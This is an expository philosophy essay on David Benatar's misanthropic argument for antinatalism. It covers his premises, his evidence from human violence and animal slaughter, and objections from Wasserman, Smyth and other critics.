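# Benatar's misanthropic argument for antinatalism

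## Benatar's case against procreation before 2015

David Benatar's misanthropic argument is that people ordinarily have a duty not to have children, because humans cause vast amounts of pain, suffering and death to one another and to animals, and a new human will very likely add to the total. Benatar, a South African philosopher, published the argument in full in 2015, when he headed the philosophy department at the University of Cape Town. He was already well known for opposing procreation on the quite different ground that coming into existence harms the children themselves.

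### Antinatalism and its two families of argument

Antinatalism is the view that it is always or almost always wrong to bring new people into existence. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, note that the word has no universally accepted definition, and that two standard French dictionaries apply it to anyone who aims to limit the birth rate. That would include a government that wanted smaller families for economic reasons. Philosophers mostly use the word for a fairly narrow moral claim. Benatar (2015), in *‘We Are Creatures That Should Not Exist’*, an article for general readers, describes antinatalism as a view only about the morality of procreation. He welcomes human extinction only if it happens because people stop having children, and he denies that antinatalists have to favour suicide or killing. The Internet Encyclopedia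 of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* reports that he thinks contraception and early abortion are morally required but opposes laws that would compel them.

Benatar classifies arguments for antinatalism by who is harmed. A philanthropic argument concerns harm to the person whom the parents create. "Philanthropic" here means loving humankind, not giving to charity. The misanthropic argument concerns the harm that the new person does to other people and animals. Accepting it requires only a low opinion of how humans behave, not hatred of them.

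Benatar's own philanthropic arguments are the asymmetry argument and the quality-of-life argument, but other philosophers have made others. Seana Shiffrin and several others have developed an argument from consent, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a story about a millionaire. He wants to enrich the inhabitants of an island but cannot communicate with them, so he flies over and drops gold cubes worth a million dollars each. One cube breaks a woman's arm. She may well be better off on balance, yet he seems to have wronged her, because he risked injuring her without her consent, and did so only to give her a benefit rather than to save her from something worse. According to the consent argument, parents treat their children the same way.

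The duty in the misanthropic argument is presumptive, meaning that it holds unless a strong enough reason defeats it. Suppose Anna has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. If her daughter breaks a leg that morning, Anna may go to the hospital instead, and the friend has no grounds for complaint. If Anna would simply rather stay in bed, she still has a duty to help. She needs a special justification only if she breaks the promise. Benatar argues that would-be parents likewise need a weighty reason to have a child.

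### The asymmetry argument

In his first book on the subject, *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar starts from two claims that hardly anyone disputes: the presence of pain is bad, and the presence of pleasure is good. He sees an asymmetry between their absences. His third claim is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that good. His fourth is that the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. Pain and pleasure are examples here of harms and benefits in general.

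He then compares two scenarios, one in which a given person exists and one in which that person never does:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present, which is bad | absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | present, which is good | absent, which is not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing with respect to pain, and that existing is no better with respect to pleasure. Many readers resist the second claim, since "good" sounds better than "not bad". Benatar replies that they are picturing the wrong kind of absence. A living person who misses out on a pleasure is in a neutral state and could have been in a pleasant one, whereas someone who never exists is in no state at all and so is not deprived of anything. On this view, a pleasure is an advantage over its absence only where the absence would have been bad. Existence therefore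 has a disadvantage in pain and no advantage in pleasure, so coming into existence is a net harm to anyone whose life contains any pain, however much pleasure it also contains. Benatar allows one exception, which he regards as purely hypothetical, in which a life with nothing bad in it would be neither a harm nor a benefit.

Benatar calls the absence of pain good even when nobody exists to be spared it, which may seem odd. He explains that the judgement refers to the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. He grants that this is a loose way of talking, and he does not suppose that unborn beneficiaries exist.

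Benatar's evidence for the asymmetry is indirect: it would explain four judgements that people already tend to make. Most of us think that a couple who knew their child would be miserable should not conceive it, but not that a couple whose child would be happy must conceive it. It is strange to have a child for the child's own sake, but not to refrain from having one for its sake. Parents can regret a miserable child's existence on the child's behalf, but nobody can regret, on behalf of a child who never existed, that it missed out. And we feel sorry for people suffering in distant countries, but do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island or on Mars. Benatar does not claim that this is a proof. A reader can give up all four judgements rather than accept his conclusion, and he says he cannot hope to persuade anyone who would prefer to do so.

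### How bad lives are, and whether to go on with them

Even if the asymmetry argument works, it doesn't establish how large the harm is. Ninety blissful years with one toothache would count as a net harm, but one that should hardly worry a prospective parent. David Wasserman, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health and Benatar's opponent in their book *Debating Procreation* (2015), makes this point in *Ethics in Focus with David Benatar and David Wasserman*, a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics. He thinks the moral weight lies chiefly in the quality-of-life argument.

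According to that argument, even the best human lives are much worse than people think. Most people report being satisfied with their lives, so Benatar begins by arguing that such reports are unreliable. He draws on psychological research into the Pollyanna principle, the tendency to recall good experiences more readily than bad ones and to expect the future to go better than it does. People also adapt to misfortune, so someone whose circumstances have permanently worsened may eventually report being about as content as before. And they tend to judge their lives against their neighbours' lives, so they overlook the troubles that everyone shares.

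After setting aside the reports, Benatar considers the three standard philosophical accounts of what makes a life go well (pleasant experience, the satisfaction of desires, and a list of objective goods such as knowledge) and argues that human lives fall short on each. His standards are high. Hauskeller (2015), in *David Benatar Debating Procreation*, a review of the later book, quotes him as saying that even the cleverest and best-educated people are far closer to total ignorance than to omniscience, and that a life of ninety years is much nearer to one year than to a thousand.

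Benatar also offers a less pessimistic version of the argument, based on risk. In the 2015 article, he cites figures showing that 40% of men and 37% of women in Britain develop cancer at some point. He calls these "terrible odds" and thinks it reckless to impose them on somebody else. Even a person who believes that most lives turn out well could find this argument compelling, because the child bears the harm from a risk the parents chose to take.

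Benatar holds that no actual life is worth starting but that many are worth continuing. He argues that the phrase "a life worth living" conflates these two judgements, which have different standards. Most people think that losing a limb does not make a life worth ending, yet many of them think it better not to conceive a child who would lack a limb. Benatar's explanation is that someone who already exists usually has a strong interest in continuing to live, which only a great deal of suffering can outweigh, while someone who does not exist has no interest in starting to live. He regards death as normally a further harm, and as one of the things that make it bad to be born. He thinks suicide is rational more often than most people suppose, but he leaves the judgement to the person whose life it is and emphasises the grief that suicide causes those left behind.

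### When the victims are other people and animals

These arguments all concern how existence turns out for the person who exists, so a reader who thinks life usually goes well can reject them. The misanthropic argument is much harder to reject in this way. A child who will have a splendid life, by her own standards or any objective one, will still probably eat meat for decades and use a good deal of energy. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Benatar emphasises that he has ordinary people in mind, including those raised well by good parents, and that much of the damage they do is unwitting. How much the child enjoys her life makes no difference to the animals she eats. Someone could therefore accept the misanthropic argument and still believe that human lives are wonderful for the people who live them.

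The same goes for gratitude for being born. Andy Cullison, who conducted the interview, put to Benatar the objection that most people, asked at thirty, would say they would have agreed to being born, so a parent can reasonably predict a future child's consent. Benatar replies that preferences adapt to circumstances. People lobotomized without their consent might not mind afterwards, and slaves given a daily drug might be content with slavery, but neither fact would excuse what was done to them. It is a lot to ask of contented thirty-year-olds to consider that their contentment is of the same kind. Benatar doesn't need this reply to defend the misanthropic argument, because that argument concerns the harm people do to others, and a person's gladness to be alive doesn't answer it any more than a factory owner's delight with the factory settles the complaint of the people who live downstream.

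Critics have sometimes overlooked this difference. In *David Benatar and David Wasserman, Debating Procreation*, a largely admiring review, Magnusson (2016) objects that each of Benatar's arguments requires the bads of human life to dramatically outweigh the goods, and that few people will recognise their own lives in so bleak a picture. This is a fair objection to the quality-of-life argument. But when applied to the misanthropic argument, it seems to merge how well people's lives go for them with how much damage they do, and only the damage matters to that argument.

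Benatar's conclusion becomes less absolute when the victims are others rather than the child. Under the asymmetry argument, a child's future pleasures cannot count in favour of creating it, however great they are. The misanthropic argument has no such restriction. If harm to others is a reason against having a child, then good done to others looks like a reason in favour, and enough of it would defeat the presumptive duty not to procreate. The argument also depends on how human beings happen to behave. Benatar wrote in 2006 that procreation would remain unacceptable even in a world with much less suffering than ours, but he could not say the same on misanthropic grounds about a world in which people had become harmless. He largely accepts this. In the interview he describes the misanthropic conclusion as less categorical than the philanthropic one, though in the abstract of *The Misanthropic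 Argument for Anti-natalism* (Benatar 2015) he writes that the duty not to create new humans is "very rarely if ever defeated", which would leave little difference in practice.

Benatar sees no conflict in making both kinds of argument, and there does not appear to be one. Someone can want to spare people suffering and also think badly of what they do, since the same person can both suffer harm and cause it. For readers already convinced by the asymmetry argument, the misanthropic argument adds another reason for the same conclusion. It matters most to people who think that the asymmetry argument fails and that life is, on the whole, good.

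### From a sketch to a chapter

Benatar had already sketched the misanthropic argument in *Better Never to Have Been*. He promises "very compelling misanthropic arguments" in the introduction and spends three paragraphs on the matter in the closing section. There he calls the argument "superb" and rests it on a premise he considers indisputable, that humans cause colossal amounts of suffering. He mentions the billions of animals that people rear and kill each year, the animals that lose their habitat or suffer from pollution, and plain cruelty. He concedes that other species, especially carnivores, also cause suffering, but calls humans "the most destructive and harmful species on earth". He suggests that readers unwilling to follow the argument all the way to extinction could still use it to defend a radical reduction of the human population. Reviewers in 2015 and 2016 slightly understated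 this earlier treatment when they described the argument as more or less new. Hauskeller wrote that Benatar had "only alluded to" it in the earlier book, and Magnusson counted it as the one new argument of the three.

Benatar says his own arguments have not been misanthropic. He adds that the misanthropic argument does not go as far as they do, partly because other animals would continue to suffer after the last human died. He expects readers to resist that argument even more than the rest of the book.

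The 2006 sketch lacks a principle connecting all this harm to a particular couple's decision to have children. Benatar observes that there would be far less suffering if there were no more humans, but this observation about outcomes does not establish what anyone owes to whom. He also does not consider in those paragraphs whether the good that people do might make up for the harm. The 2015 version includes a premise about duty, extensive evidence, and a reply to the objection that the good offsets the harm.

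That version was published twice in 2015. *Debating Procreation* came out first, around the middle of the year; Benatar wrote one half and Wasserman the other. The misanthropic argument is its fourth chapter, the last part of a cumulative case, after the philanthropic chapters on the asymmetry and on the quality of life. The argument is also chapter 1 (pages 34 to 64) of *Permissible Progeny?*, a collection edited by Sarah Hannan, Samantha Brennan and Richard Vernon. Nelson, in a review also titled *Permissible Progeny?*, traces the collection to a conference at Western University in Ontario in June 2013. Benatar's chapter in the collection, with a publication date of 1 September 2015, presents the argument without the two philanthropic chapters and includes an appendix on aesthetic reasons against procreation.

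## The argument of 2015 and the evidence for it

In both of the 2015 versions, Benatar's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a presumptive duty not to create new members of any species that causes, and will probably go on causing, pain, suffering and death on a vast scale.
2. Humans do cause harm of these kinds on a vast scale.
3. So people have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

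We can call the first premise the duty premise and the second the harm premise. The 2006 sketch lacked the duty premise. Because the duty premise concerns future harm, past massacres matter only as evidence of how people are likely to behave from now on. Strictly speaking, the harm premise also needs a clause about the future for the conclusion to follow. Benatar in effect supplies it by arguing that the harm comes from a dark side of human nature, which is unlikely to change soon.

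The duty covers only a person's own conduct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Benatar infers only that one should not produce more members of a dangerous species oneself, not that anyone may kill them or prevent them from breeding. In his article for general readers, Benatar adds that murder would violate the rights of people who may prefer not to die. In an article on antinatalism from Australia's Ethics Centre, he answers the charge of "ecofascism" by saying that people who think humans are bad for the environment have accepted only the "eco" part, and that antinatalists should oppose the rest.

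The argument requires only that a new member of the species is likely to do significant harm, not that every member is dangerous. A landlord who knows that most heaters of a certain make leak gas should not install one, even though some are safe. "Vast" refers to the species as a whole. Smyth, in *Nothing Personal*, a critique of Benatar's approach to ethics, notes that Benatar is concerned with the total suffering that humans cause, not the average per person.

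### The breeders of a destructive species

Benatar supports the duty premise mainly with a comparison. If some people bred a species of animal that was as destructive to humans and other animals as humans are, he expects that there would be "widespread condemnation" of the breeders. Anyone who would condemn them but sees nothing wrong with having children needs to identify a relevant difference between the two cases.

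Magnusson, in his review of Benatar and Wasserman, says that Benatar defends the duty premise "perhaps too briefly" and spends most of the chapter on the harm premise. According to the encyclopedia entry, the harm premise is the one most in need of defence. Magnusson seems to be right that the duty premise needs more support. Few readers will deny that humans cause enormous harm, but many will doubt that this gives a particular couple a duty to remain childless.

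The comparison is less persuasive than it first seems, because people who create a new species are responsible for all the harm it does, whereas a couple adds one person to a population of billions. A closer comparison would be someone who breeds a single cane toad in Queensland, where millions already poison the native animals that try to eat them. Most people would probably think this wrong, though not very wrong, and would excuse it for a fairly modest reason. If so, the duty still holds but is much easier to override.

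Benatar also describes only the harm the animals do. If they nursed their sick, composed songs and occasionally rescued strangers, readers might want to know more before condemning the breeders. Benatar can reply that he deals with good behaviour separately, as something that might defeat the duty. That is a fair reply, but it means that the example supports only a presumption, whose strength is still unknown.

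Hardly anyone condemns people who breed cats, even though domestic cats kill very large numbers of birds and small mammals. This suggests that people would condemn the imagined breeders mostly because of the danger to humans. But nearly all the deaths in Benatar's evidence are of animals, so readers who care little about animals may agree with him about the breeders and still not be moved by most of his evidence against humans.

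### What people do to one another

Benatar's evidence for the harm premise begins with human irrationality. He argues that we should not judge the species by the achievements of exceptional people, because most humans could never match them. Psychologists have documented many biases that distort how people think and act, and he concludes that humans are "an amazingly stupid species". People take up smoking although they know it is dangerous and addictive, they drive while drunk, and they believe advertisements. Smoking mainly harms the smoker, so it would fit better in the quality-of-life argument. He seems to include it to help explain why people also harm others so readily.

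People also conform, and they obey authority even when it means hurting somebody. A second review of Benatar and Wasserman lists witch trials and the Stanford prison experiment among Benatar's examples. In that 1971 experiment, student volunteers played guards and prisoners, and some of the guards became abusive within days. Its reputation has declined since Benatar wrote, because archival research showed that the organisers had encouraged the guards to be tough. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary people turn cruel when left to themselves, though it may still be some evidence that they do what an authority wants.

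The historical evidence is much stronger. Benatar writes that people have murdered many hundreds of millions of others in mass killings. His list for the twentieth century includes the genocides of the Herero in German South-West Africa, the Armenians, the Jews, Roma and Sinti, the Tutsis and the Bosnian Muslims, and the mass killings under Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot. He also holds Genghis Khan responsible for the deaths of 11.1% of all the people then alive. Thirteenth-century records can't support such a precise figure, but the argument doesn't depend on that precision. Benatar then describes how the victims died, because he thinks readers can lose sight of what each victim went through when the numbers are so large.

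Benatar goes on to rape, torture, enslavement and assault, and ends with ordinary wrongs such as lying, cheating, speaking hurtfully, betraying confidences and being ungrateful. Wrongdoers are rarely brought to justice. Many of the worst rulers in history stayed in power until they died of natural causes, and others went into exile or enjoyed a peaceful retirement. He thinks this happens because bad people lack the scruples that restrain others, and because external restraints are often missing or too weak.

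These kinds of wrongdoing differ in how much they should concern prospective parents. Genocide causes vast harm, but most people never take part in one, and a couple can reasonably expect that their child won't either. Nearly everybody lies and is sometimes unkind, but the harm is usually slight. Killing animals for food causes vast harm and is almost universal, so it is the most important evidence in the chapter.

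### Animals and the environment

These are the yearly totals that Benatar gave in 2015, as the encyclopedia entry reports them:

| How humans use or kill the animals | Number of animals a year |
|---|---|
| Slaughter of land animals for food, including birds | over 63 billion |
| Killing of aquatic animals for food and other uses | about 103.6 billion |
| Bycatch (sea animals that fishing nets catch unintentionally) | 5 billion |
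| Experiments | at least 115 million |

The total is roughly 172 billion. It excludes the hundreds of millions of male chicks that the egg industry kills because they will never lay eggs, and the millions of dogs and cats that people in Asia eat. Benatar adds that the overwhelming majority of the deaths are painful and stressful. Since most people eat meat, most people share responsibility for these deaths.

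The land animals alone come to about 173 million a day. A week of their slaughter therefore exceeds Benatar's figure for all the mass killings in history, if "many hundreds of millions" means less than a billion or so. Experiments on animals, which attract much public protest, account for less than 0.1% of the total. More than 60% of the animals are aquatic, so someone who doubts that fish can suffer would discount most of the total. That would still leave 63 billion mammals and birds each year, and few people doubt that those can suffer.

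How much all this matters depends on the moral weight of animals. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Wasserman agrees that humans do enormous evil but gives less weight than Benatar does to what they do to animals. He says he gives it more weight than he used to, partly because of Benatar's arguments.

Benatar's last set of evidence is environmental. People pollute the air, rivers and oceans, and their carbon dioxide emissions warm the climate. Melting ice deprives some animals of their habitat, and rising seas threaten low-lying countries such as Tuvalu and the Maldives. Emissions per person are lower in developing countries, but birth rates there tend to be much higher. In the abstract of his chapter, Benatar treats environmental destruction as one way humans harm other people and animals. On this view, a poisoned lake matters because of the creatures that drink from it or live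 in it. The loss of wild habitat is harder to assess because much depends on how well the animals there were living.

Some of the environmental evidence needs correcting. The encyclopedia's summary describes the human population as growing exponentially, but by 2015 the growth rate had fallen to roughly half its 1960s peak. Benatar also cites the depletion of the ozone layer, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the layer has begun to recover. This is only one success, and the climate has continued to warm, but it shows that people sometimes stop causing a harm once they understand it. That matters because the duty premise applies only to species likely to go on causing harm.

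### Whether human good outweighs the harm

Humans also cure diseases, rescue strangers and look after injured animals. Benatar accepts that enough good of this kind would defeat the presumptive duty, but he places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks there is enough. The good would have to make up for the harm people do to one another, the billions of animals they kill each year and the damage they do to the environment. Some of this good only repairs harm that other humans have done. A surgeon who saves a stabbing victim does something admirable, but at best restores the victim to his condition before the attack.

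It seems fair to put the burden of proof on the optimist if one already accepts the duty premise, just as someone who breaks a promise has to justify breaking it. But failing to show that the good outweighs the harm is different from showing that it doesn't, and nobody has a common scale for weighing the invention of vaccines against the lives of battery hens. The optimist also faces the problem that the benefits and harms go to different individuals, since the hens gain nothing from the vaccines.

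Benatar also disputes how much good is needed to make up for a given harm. He asks whether saving two lives would outweigh one violent murder, and he thinks the right number is much higher. Most people would agree that nobody may commit a murder to save two others, but that doesn't settle how to compare outcomes. If a man murders someone and a year later saves two people from an earthquake when nobody else could have, one more person is alive than if he had never existed. It is not absurd to think that this is better overall, even though the rescue doesn't excuse the murder. Parents don't themselves commit their child's future crimes, so it isn't obvious that the stricter standard for committing murder should apply to them.

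### Benefits to people who need not exist

Benatar refuses to count benefits to future generations as a justification for having a child. He argues that if people complied with the presumptive duty, there would be no future generations to benefit. This excludes much of the good that a child might go on to do. A girl born in 2015 might work as a nurse until the 2080s, and by the end of her career most of her patients will be younger than she is, so the good she does them would not count.

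The encyclopedia entry reports this reply without objecting to it, but the reply appears to exclude harms as well as benefits. If everyone complied with the duty, there would be no future victims of human violence either, so consistency would seem to require leaving out future murders along with future cures. It would also require leaving out most farm animals. Chickens reared for meat usually live for only weeks, so the chickens that a child born today will eat at the age of thirty have not hatched yet, and farmers will breed them only because there are people to eat them. If we ignore everyone whose existence depends on further human procreation, much of the best evidence for the misanthropic argument disappears. The harm to people and animals who are already alive would still count, as would the harm to wild animals that will be born in any case, including most of the fish that people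 catch at sea.

Benatar could avoid this result by counting harms to those who need not exist while ignoring benefits to them, but that would rely on the asymmetry argument or something very like it. Readers who accept the asymmetry argument can give this reply, but they already have a reason not to have children. The misanthropic argument matters most for readers who reject the asymmetry argument, and they have no evident reason to treat future harms and benefits so differently.

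Even a reader who accepts some asymmetry between good and bad lives might not be able to use the reply. In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen considers the view that adding miserable lives makes an outcome worse in one respect, while adding good lives does not make it better in any respect. Some philosophers have concluded from this view that human extinction would be desirable. Mogensen argues that they misunderstand how the view is neutral about good lives, and that a similar misunderstanding underlies Benatar's case for antinatalism. If he is right, a person could hold such a view and still think that good future lives can help offset bad ones.

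A narrower form of the reply doesn't depend on any asymmetry. A man who floods a street and then rows his neighbours to safety can hardly claim that the rescue makes up for the flood. Similarly, if we create people who will fall ill, curing them removes a harm they would not have suffered had we not created them. This would justify discounting much of the good done by medicine and disaster relief, but not friendship, music, or anything else whose value goes beyond meeting a need.

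Another weakness of the reply is that most people will not comply with the duty. They will go on having children whatever one couple decides, so the nurse will treat patients who would have existed without her. Benatar would say that the patients' parents were wrong to have them. But firefighters do good when they put out fires set by arsonists, and nobody ignores that good just because there would be no such fires if everyone obeyed the law. So it seems that at least some benefits to future people should count, and that Benatar has to rest his case on the scale of the harm, above all to animals.

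### Exceptional children and the limits of the conclusion

A couple might concede that humanity as a whole does more harm than good but argue that their own child will be different. Benatar accepts that such exceptions are possible but doubts that prospective parents can know their child will be one. In the interview, he says people are often tempted to think their own child will not do much damage. He estimates that the average meat-eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime, a figure he considers low.

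It may be too much to ask parents to know this in advance. The duty premise requires only that a new human is likely to cause harm, so it would be reasonable to let parents rely on likelihood too. Committed vegans who intend to raise their child as a vegan have some evidence that it will do less harm than average, though the child may later eat meat. In the interview, Wasserman similarly thinks that parents may give their future child the benefit of the doubt as long as they are prepared to be vigilant, and he calls refusing to have children on these grounds "a kind of preventative extinction". He admits that there are no guarantees, since well-raised children from middle-class families in England have run off to join the Islamic State. His reply works better against fears of terrorism than against the routine harm of eating meat, which vigilant parents usually encourage.

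The conclusion is less categorical than that of the philanthropic arguments, partly because there may be exceptions and partly because it depends on present circumstances, including the size of the population. A few thousand people living much as we do now would still harm animals, but the total harm would hardly be vast. The duty might therefore lapse long before the last human died. On its own, the argument supports a much smaller population more clearly than it supports extinction.

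The misanthropic and philanthropic arguments are compatible, but it is less clear how much they add to each other. A murder is evidence for the quality-of-life argument because the victim suffers harm, and for the misanthropic argument because the killer inflicts it. Someone who accepts both arguments should not count that harm twice. Harm to animals does not overlap in this way, since the quality-of-life argument concerns only how human lives go.

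Benatar's chapter in *Permissible Progeny?* ends with an appendix of aesthetic reasons against procreation, which his moral argument does not depend on. He includes them because he holds that not all misanthropy concerns moral failings. According to Nelson, he responds to the idea that childbirth brings distinctive kinds of beauty into the world by pointing to how much excrement humans produce.

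## Critics from 2015 to 2020: the species and the single child

Benatar's argument starts from what the whole species does, but a couple deciding whether to have a child are not deciding whether humanity should continue. Early critics of the argument mostly doubted that the species' conduct gives one couple a decisive reason to remain childless.

### Wasserman and the vigilant parent

David Wasserman seems to have written little or nothing on the point in his half of *Debating Procreation*. According to the book's abstract, he focuses on Benatar's first two arguments, the asymmetry and the quality of life. Magnusson's review lists Wasserman's targets as the asymmetry argument, Shiffrin's consent argument and an argument from risk by the philosopher Matti Häyry, and a second review gives much the same list.

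In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Wasserman replies to the misanthropic argument by saying that animals count for less than Benatar thinks and that vigilant parents may trust their child to turn out well. He also uses the phrase "preventative extinction", which he had not used in the book. The phrase is an odd description of one couple's choice, since the species will survive it. It fits only if everyone makes the same choice, so Wasserman too shifts from discussing the couple to discussing the species.

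Wasserman's positive case for having children doesn't help much against the misanthropic argument. He thinks parents may expose a child to the risks of life if part of their reason is the good that the child will enjoy. In the interview he cites a study of prospective fathers, who wanted to share what they knew and to give a child a good home. Those are decent reasons to offer the child, but they don't address the harm she may do to other people and animals. Wasserman does accept that harm to others can count, since he says a couple should not have another child if they could then no longer raise their existing children reasonably. He therefore needs to explain why harm to siblings can rule out a birth when harm to strangers and animals cannot.

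Benatar replies that even well-raised people do a lot of damage through what they eat and consume. He writes that "everybody is, to varying degrees, a perpetrator" of everyday dishonesty, betrayal and unkindness (quoted in Big Think). *Keeping Our Eggs in Earth's Basket* (Visser, 2018), a master's thesis against colonising space that also defends Benatar's argument, adds the harm people do through what they buy. Phones and games consoles contain coltan, a mineral whose trade has helped to cause civil wars in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

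Few vigilant parents will stop their child from owning a phone, let alone from eating meat. So Benatar has the stronger argument here if ordinary people do serious enough harm, which depends mostly on the harm they do to animals.

### Less violence, more people

Human violence has declined. Historians estimate that homicide rates in western Europe fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. In *What Is the Question to which Anti-Natalism Is the Answer?* (2020), Smyth reports that Benatar responds to this decline by pointing to the population explosion and insisting that what matters is the total suffering humans cause, not how much each contributes.

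Suppose a country of one million people has 100 murders a year, and two centuries later has seven million people and 350 murders a year. The murder rate has halved, but there are three and a half times as many victims. Benatar is right that this is worse in one clear respect, because the increase in people who are not murdered does nothing for those who are. His reply succeeds as a defence of the harm premise, which concerns the species.

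The misanthropic argument is much less useful for persuading a couple not to have a child. They need to know how likely their own child is to hurt somebody, which depends on the rate of harm per person. The world homicide rate is about six per 100,000 people a year, or roughly one murder for every 235 lifetimes. If the population grew tenfold and the rate stayed the same, there would be ten times as many murders, but no child would be any more likely to commit one.

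Benatar doesn't need to appeal to total harm in the case of animals. People now eat almost twice as much meat per head as they did in the early 1960s, so the average harm each person does to animals has increased along with the population.

### Smyth on what moves a parent

Smyth thinks Benatar's appeal to totals reveals a gap in his argument. Prospective parents ask whether they should have a child, but Benatar tells them what happens when people in general have children. A type of action can do enormous harm even though one instance does almost none. Millions of commuters pollute a city, for example, but the air would not be noticeably cleaner if one of them stayed at home.

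One way to close the gap is rule-consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose general acceptance would have the best results. Smyth argues that Benatar assumes something like this. In his follow-up paper, Smyth formulates the assumed principle as "do what would reduce overall suffering if others also followed your example". The standard objection is that others will not follow. A couple who remain childless know that nearly everybody else will go on having children, and it is unclear why they should give up something so important for a rule that hardly anyone keeps. Smyth objects that Benatar relies on a highly contested theory without arguing for it, though he doesn't claim to have refuted the theory himself.

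He also thinks that any philosopher who tells people what to do must solve the problems of practicality and authority, which means showing how the consideration could lead a real person to form an intention and why it should outweigh the person's other reasons. A prospective parent often has very strong reasons of her own. Smyth calls an experience "existentially grounding" if she would cite it on her deathbed as part of what made her life worth living. His first example is deliberately modest, with a woman cooking a new chicken recipe to her favourite music and sitting down with a glass of wine. His next is a mother who writes about rocking her son by the fire in autumn, and for whom the boy is a way of making peace with change and loss. The follow-up paper mentions the bonds that pregnancy and childbirth can create between partners, and many parents' new appreciation of what their own parents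 did for them.

Smyth says that these reasons plainly matter to the person deciding, and that Benatar has not shown why facts about global suffering should outweigh them. He does not infer from this that having children is permissible.

Some moral realists would reject the demand for practicality. They hold that there are facts about what people have reason to do, and that these facts can apply even to someone who is not moved by them. A factory owner who poisons a river has a reason to stop even if he doesn't care about the people downstream. Smyth names Derek Parfit as a leading defender of this kind of view and concedes that it is coherent, but he thinks it would turn applied ethics into a list of verdicts that nobody is meant to act on. This objection seems too strong, because anyone who tells the owner to stop hopes he will listen, and is right even if he doesn't. But the realist has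 shown only that the owner has a reason to stop, not how much it weighs against his other reasons, so the problem of authority remains.

Smyth's objection is weakest on animals. He considers whether it would be self-indulgent to put one's own search for meaning ahead of avoiding harm to others, and replies that the harms fall on the future children themselves or on future victims of social and environmental catastrophes that no individual can prevent. This reply leaves out the chickens and other animals that the children would eat. Yet Smyth himself praises Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) as applied ethics that works, because its descriptions of animal suffering led huge numbers of readers to change what they ate. Someone who gave up meat after reading Singer already acts on the consideration that Benatar's argument mainly relies on. Practicality is not a problem in her case, and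 the remaining question is how much harm one more person would do.

### 1,690 animals

Benatar does give a figure for the individual, the 1,690 or more animals that an average meat-eater consumes in a lifetime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't explain where the number comes from, but dividing his yearly totals by a world population of seven billion and multiplying by 71 years, roughly the world life expectancy at the time, produces it almost exactly:

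| | Killed per year | Per person per year | Per 71-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 63 billion | 9.0 | 639 |
| Aquatic animals | 103.6 billion | 14.8 | 1,051 |
| Both | 166.6 billion | 23.8 | 1,690 |

Benatar very probably reached his figure this way, though the close match doesn't prove it. Visser divides the same totals among the living population and gets one animal per person every two weeks.

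If this was the method, 1,690 is an average for everyone, including babies and lifelong vegetarians, and the average for people who eat meat must be higher. That would explain why Benatar calls the estimate low. But the aquatic total also includes animals killed for purposes other than food.

Countries also differ widely from this average. American slaughterhouses kill more than nine billion land animals a year for a population of around 320 million. Allowing for exports, that is about 25 a person, nearly three times the world figure, and almost 2,000 over a life of 79 years, not counting fish. Diet matters just as much. Someone who ate the world average amount of meat would eat fewer than twenty cattle in a lifetime if it were all beef, but well over a thousand birds if it were all chicken. Chickens also tend to live in worse conditions than cattle, so a child who grows up to prefer beef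 may do far less harm to animals than one who prefers chicken, although beef is worse for the climate.

These numbers weaken Smyth's point that one new person would contribute insignificantly to the world's suffering. The contribution is tiny as a proportion, about one part in seven billion, but a small share of an enormous total can still be a large harm. A man who killed 1,690 animals for no good reason could not excuse himself by pointing out that other people had killed billions.

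Suppose that the harm to each animal matters only one hundred-thousandth as much as a murder. The average person's toll would then be equivalent to about 0.017 murders, or four times the average person's share of actual murders. Without the aquatic animals, it would still be one and a half times that share. For his discount to succeed, Wasserman would need to give animals almost no weight, or to deny that small harms to many individuals add up in this way. Some philosophers do deny that, but he does not say in the interview that he does.

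An extra customer's demand raises the price of meat slightly, and other people then buy a little less, so farmers do not rear as many extra animals as she eats. One more person therefore probably adds somewhat fewer than 1,690 animals. Benatar also has to be careful about combining his replies. When critics mention the decline of violence, he says that individual contributions are not what matters, but his best evidence about a single child is the figure for one meat-eater, which is an individual contribution.

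It is harder to settle whether 1,690 animals outweigh a parent's reasons for wanting a child. Most people already think that the taste of meat is reason enough to have animals killed, and they are unlikely to think that raising a child is a worse reason. The argument has most force for people who believe that eating meat is seriously wrong, but they are also the most likely to raise a vegan child, who would not eat those animals.

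### A vegan child

Taken literally, the duty premise covers vegans too, because they belong to the same destructive species as everyone else. But it is hard to see why belonging to the species should matter in itself. Insurers charge young drivers more because young drivers have more accidents, but that is no reason to charge a nineteen-year-old who never drives. Similarly, the species' record is evidence about what an unknown child will do, and parents who have better evidence about their own child should use it.

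Even so, if there is a one-in-four chance that a vegan child will switch to an average diet at eighteen and keep to it, the expected number of animals killed is about 315, which is less than a fifth of Benatar's figure but still a lot of animals. A vegetarian upbringing would help less than one might expect, since egg producers kill the male chicks of laying breeds.

Growing crops kills animals as well. Austin-Eames (2024), in *Should vegans have children?*, reviews a dispute that began when Steven Davis argued in 2003 that ploughing and other field work kill so many animals that some vegan diets do more harm than diets with meat. Jan Deckers later added that Davis had ignored earthworms and other invertebrates. But Gaverick Matheny objected that Davis had compared total deaths rather than deaths per person fed, and Bob Fischer and Andy Lamey objected that he had generalised from mice in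 grain fields to all plant agriculture. Austin-Eames concludes that there isn't good enough reason to accept Davis's estimates. A vegan's diet therefore still kills some animals, though nobody knows how many, and her energy use and phone are further sources of harm.

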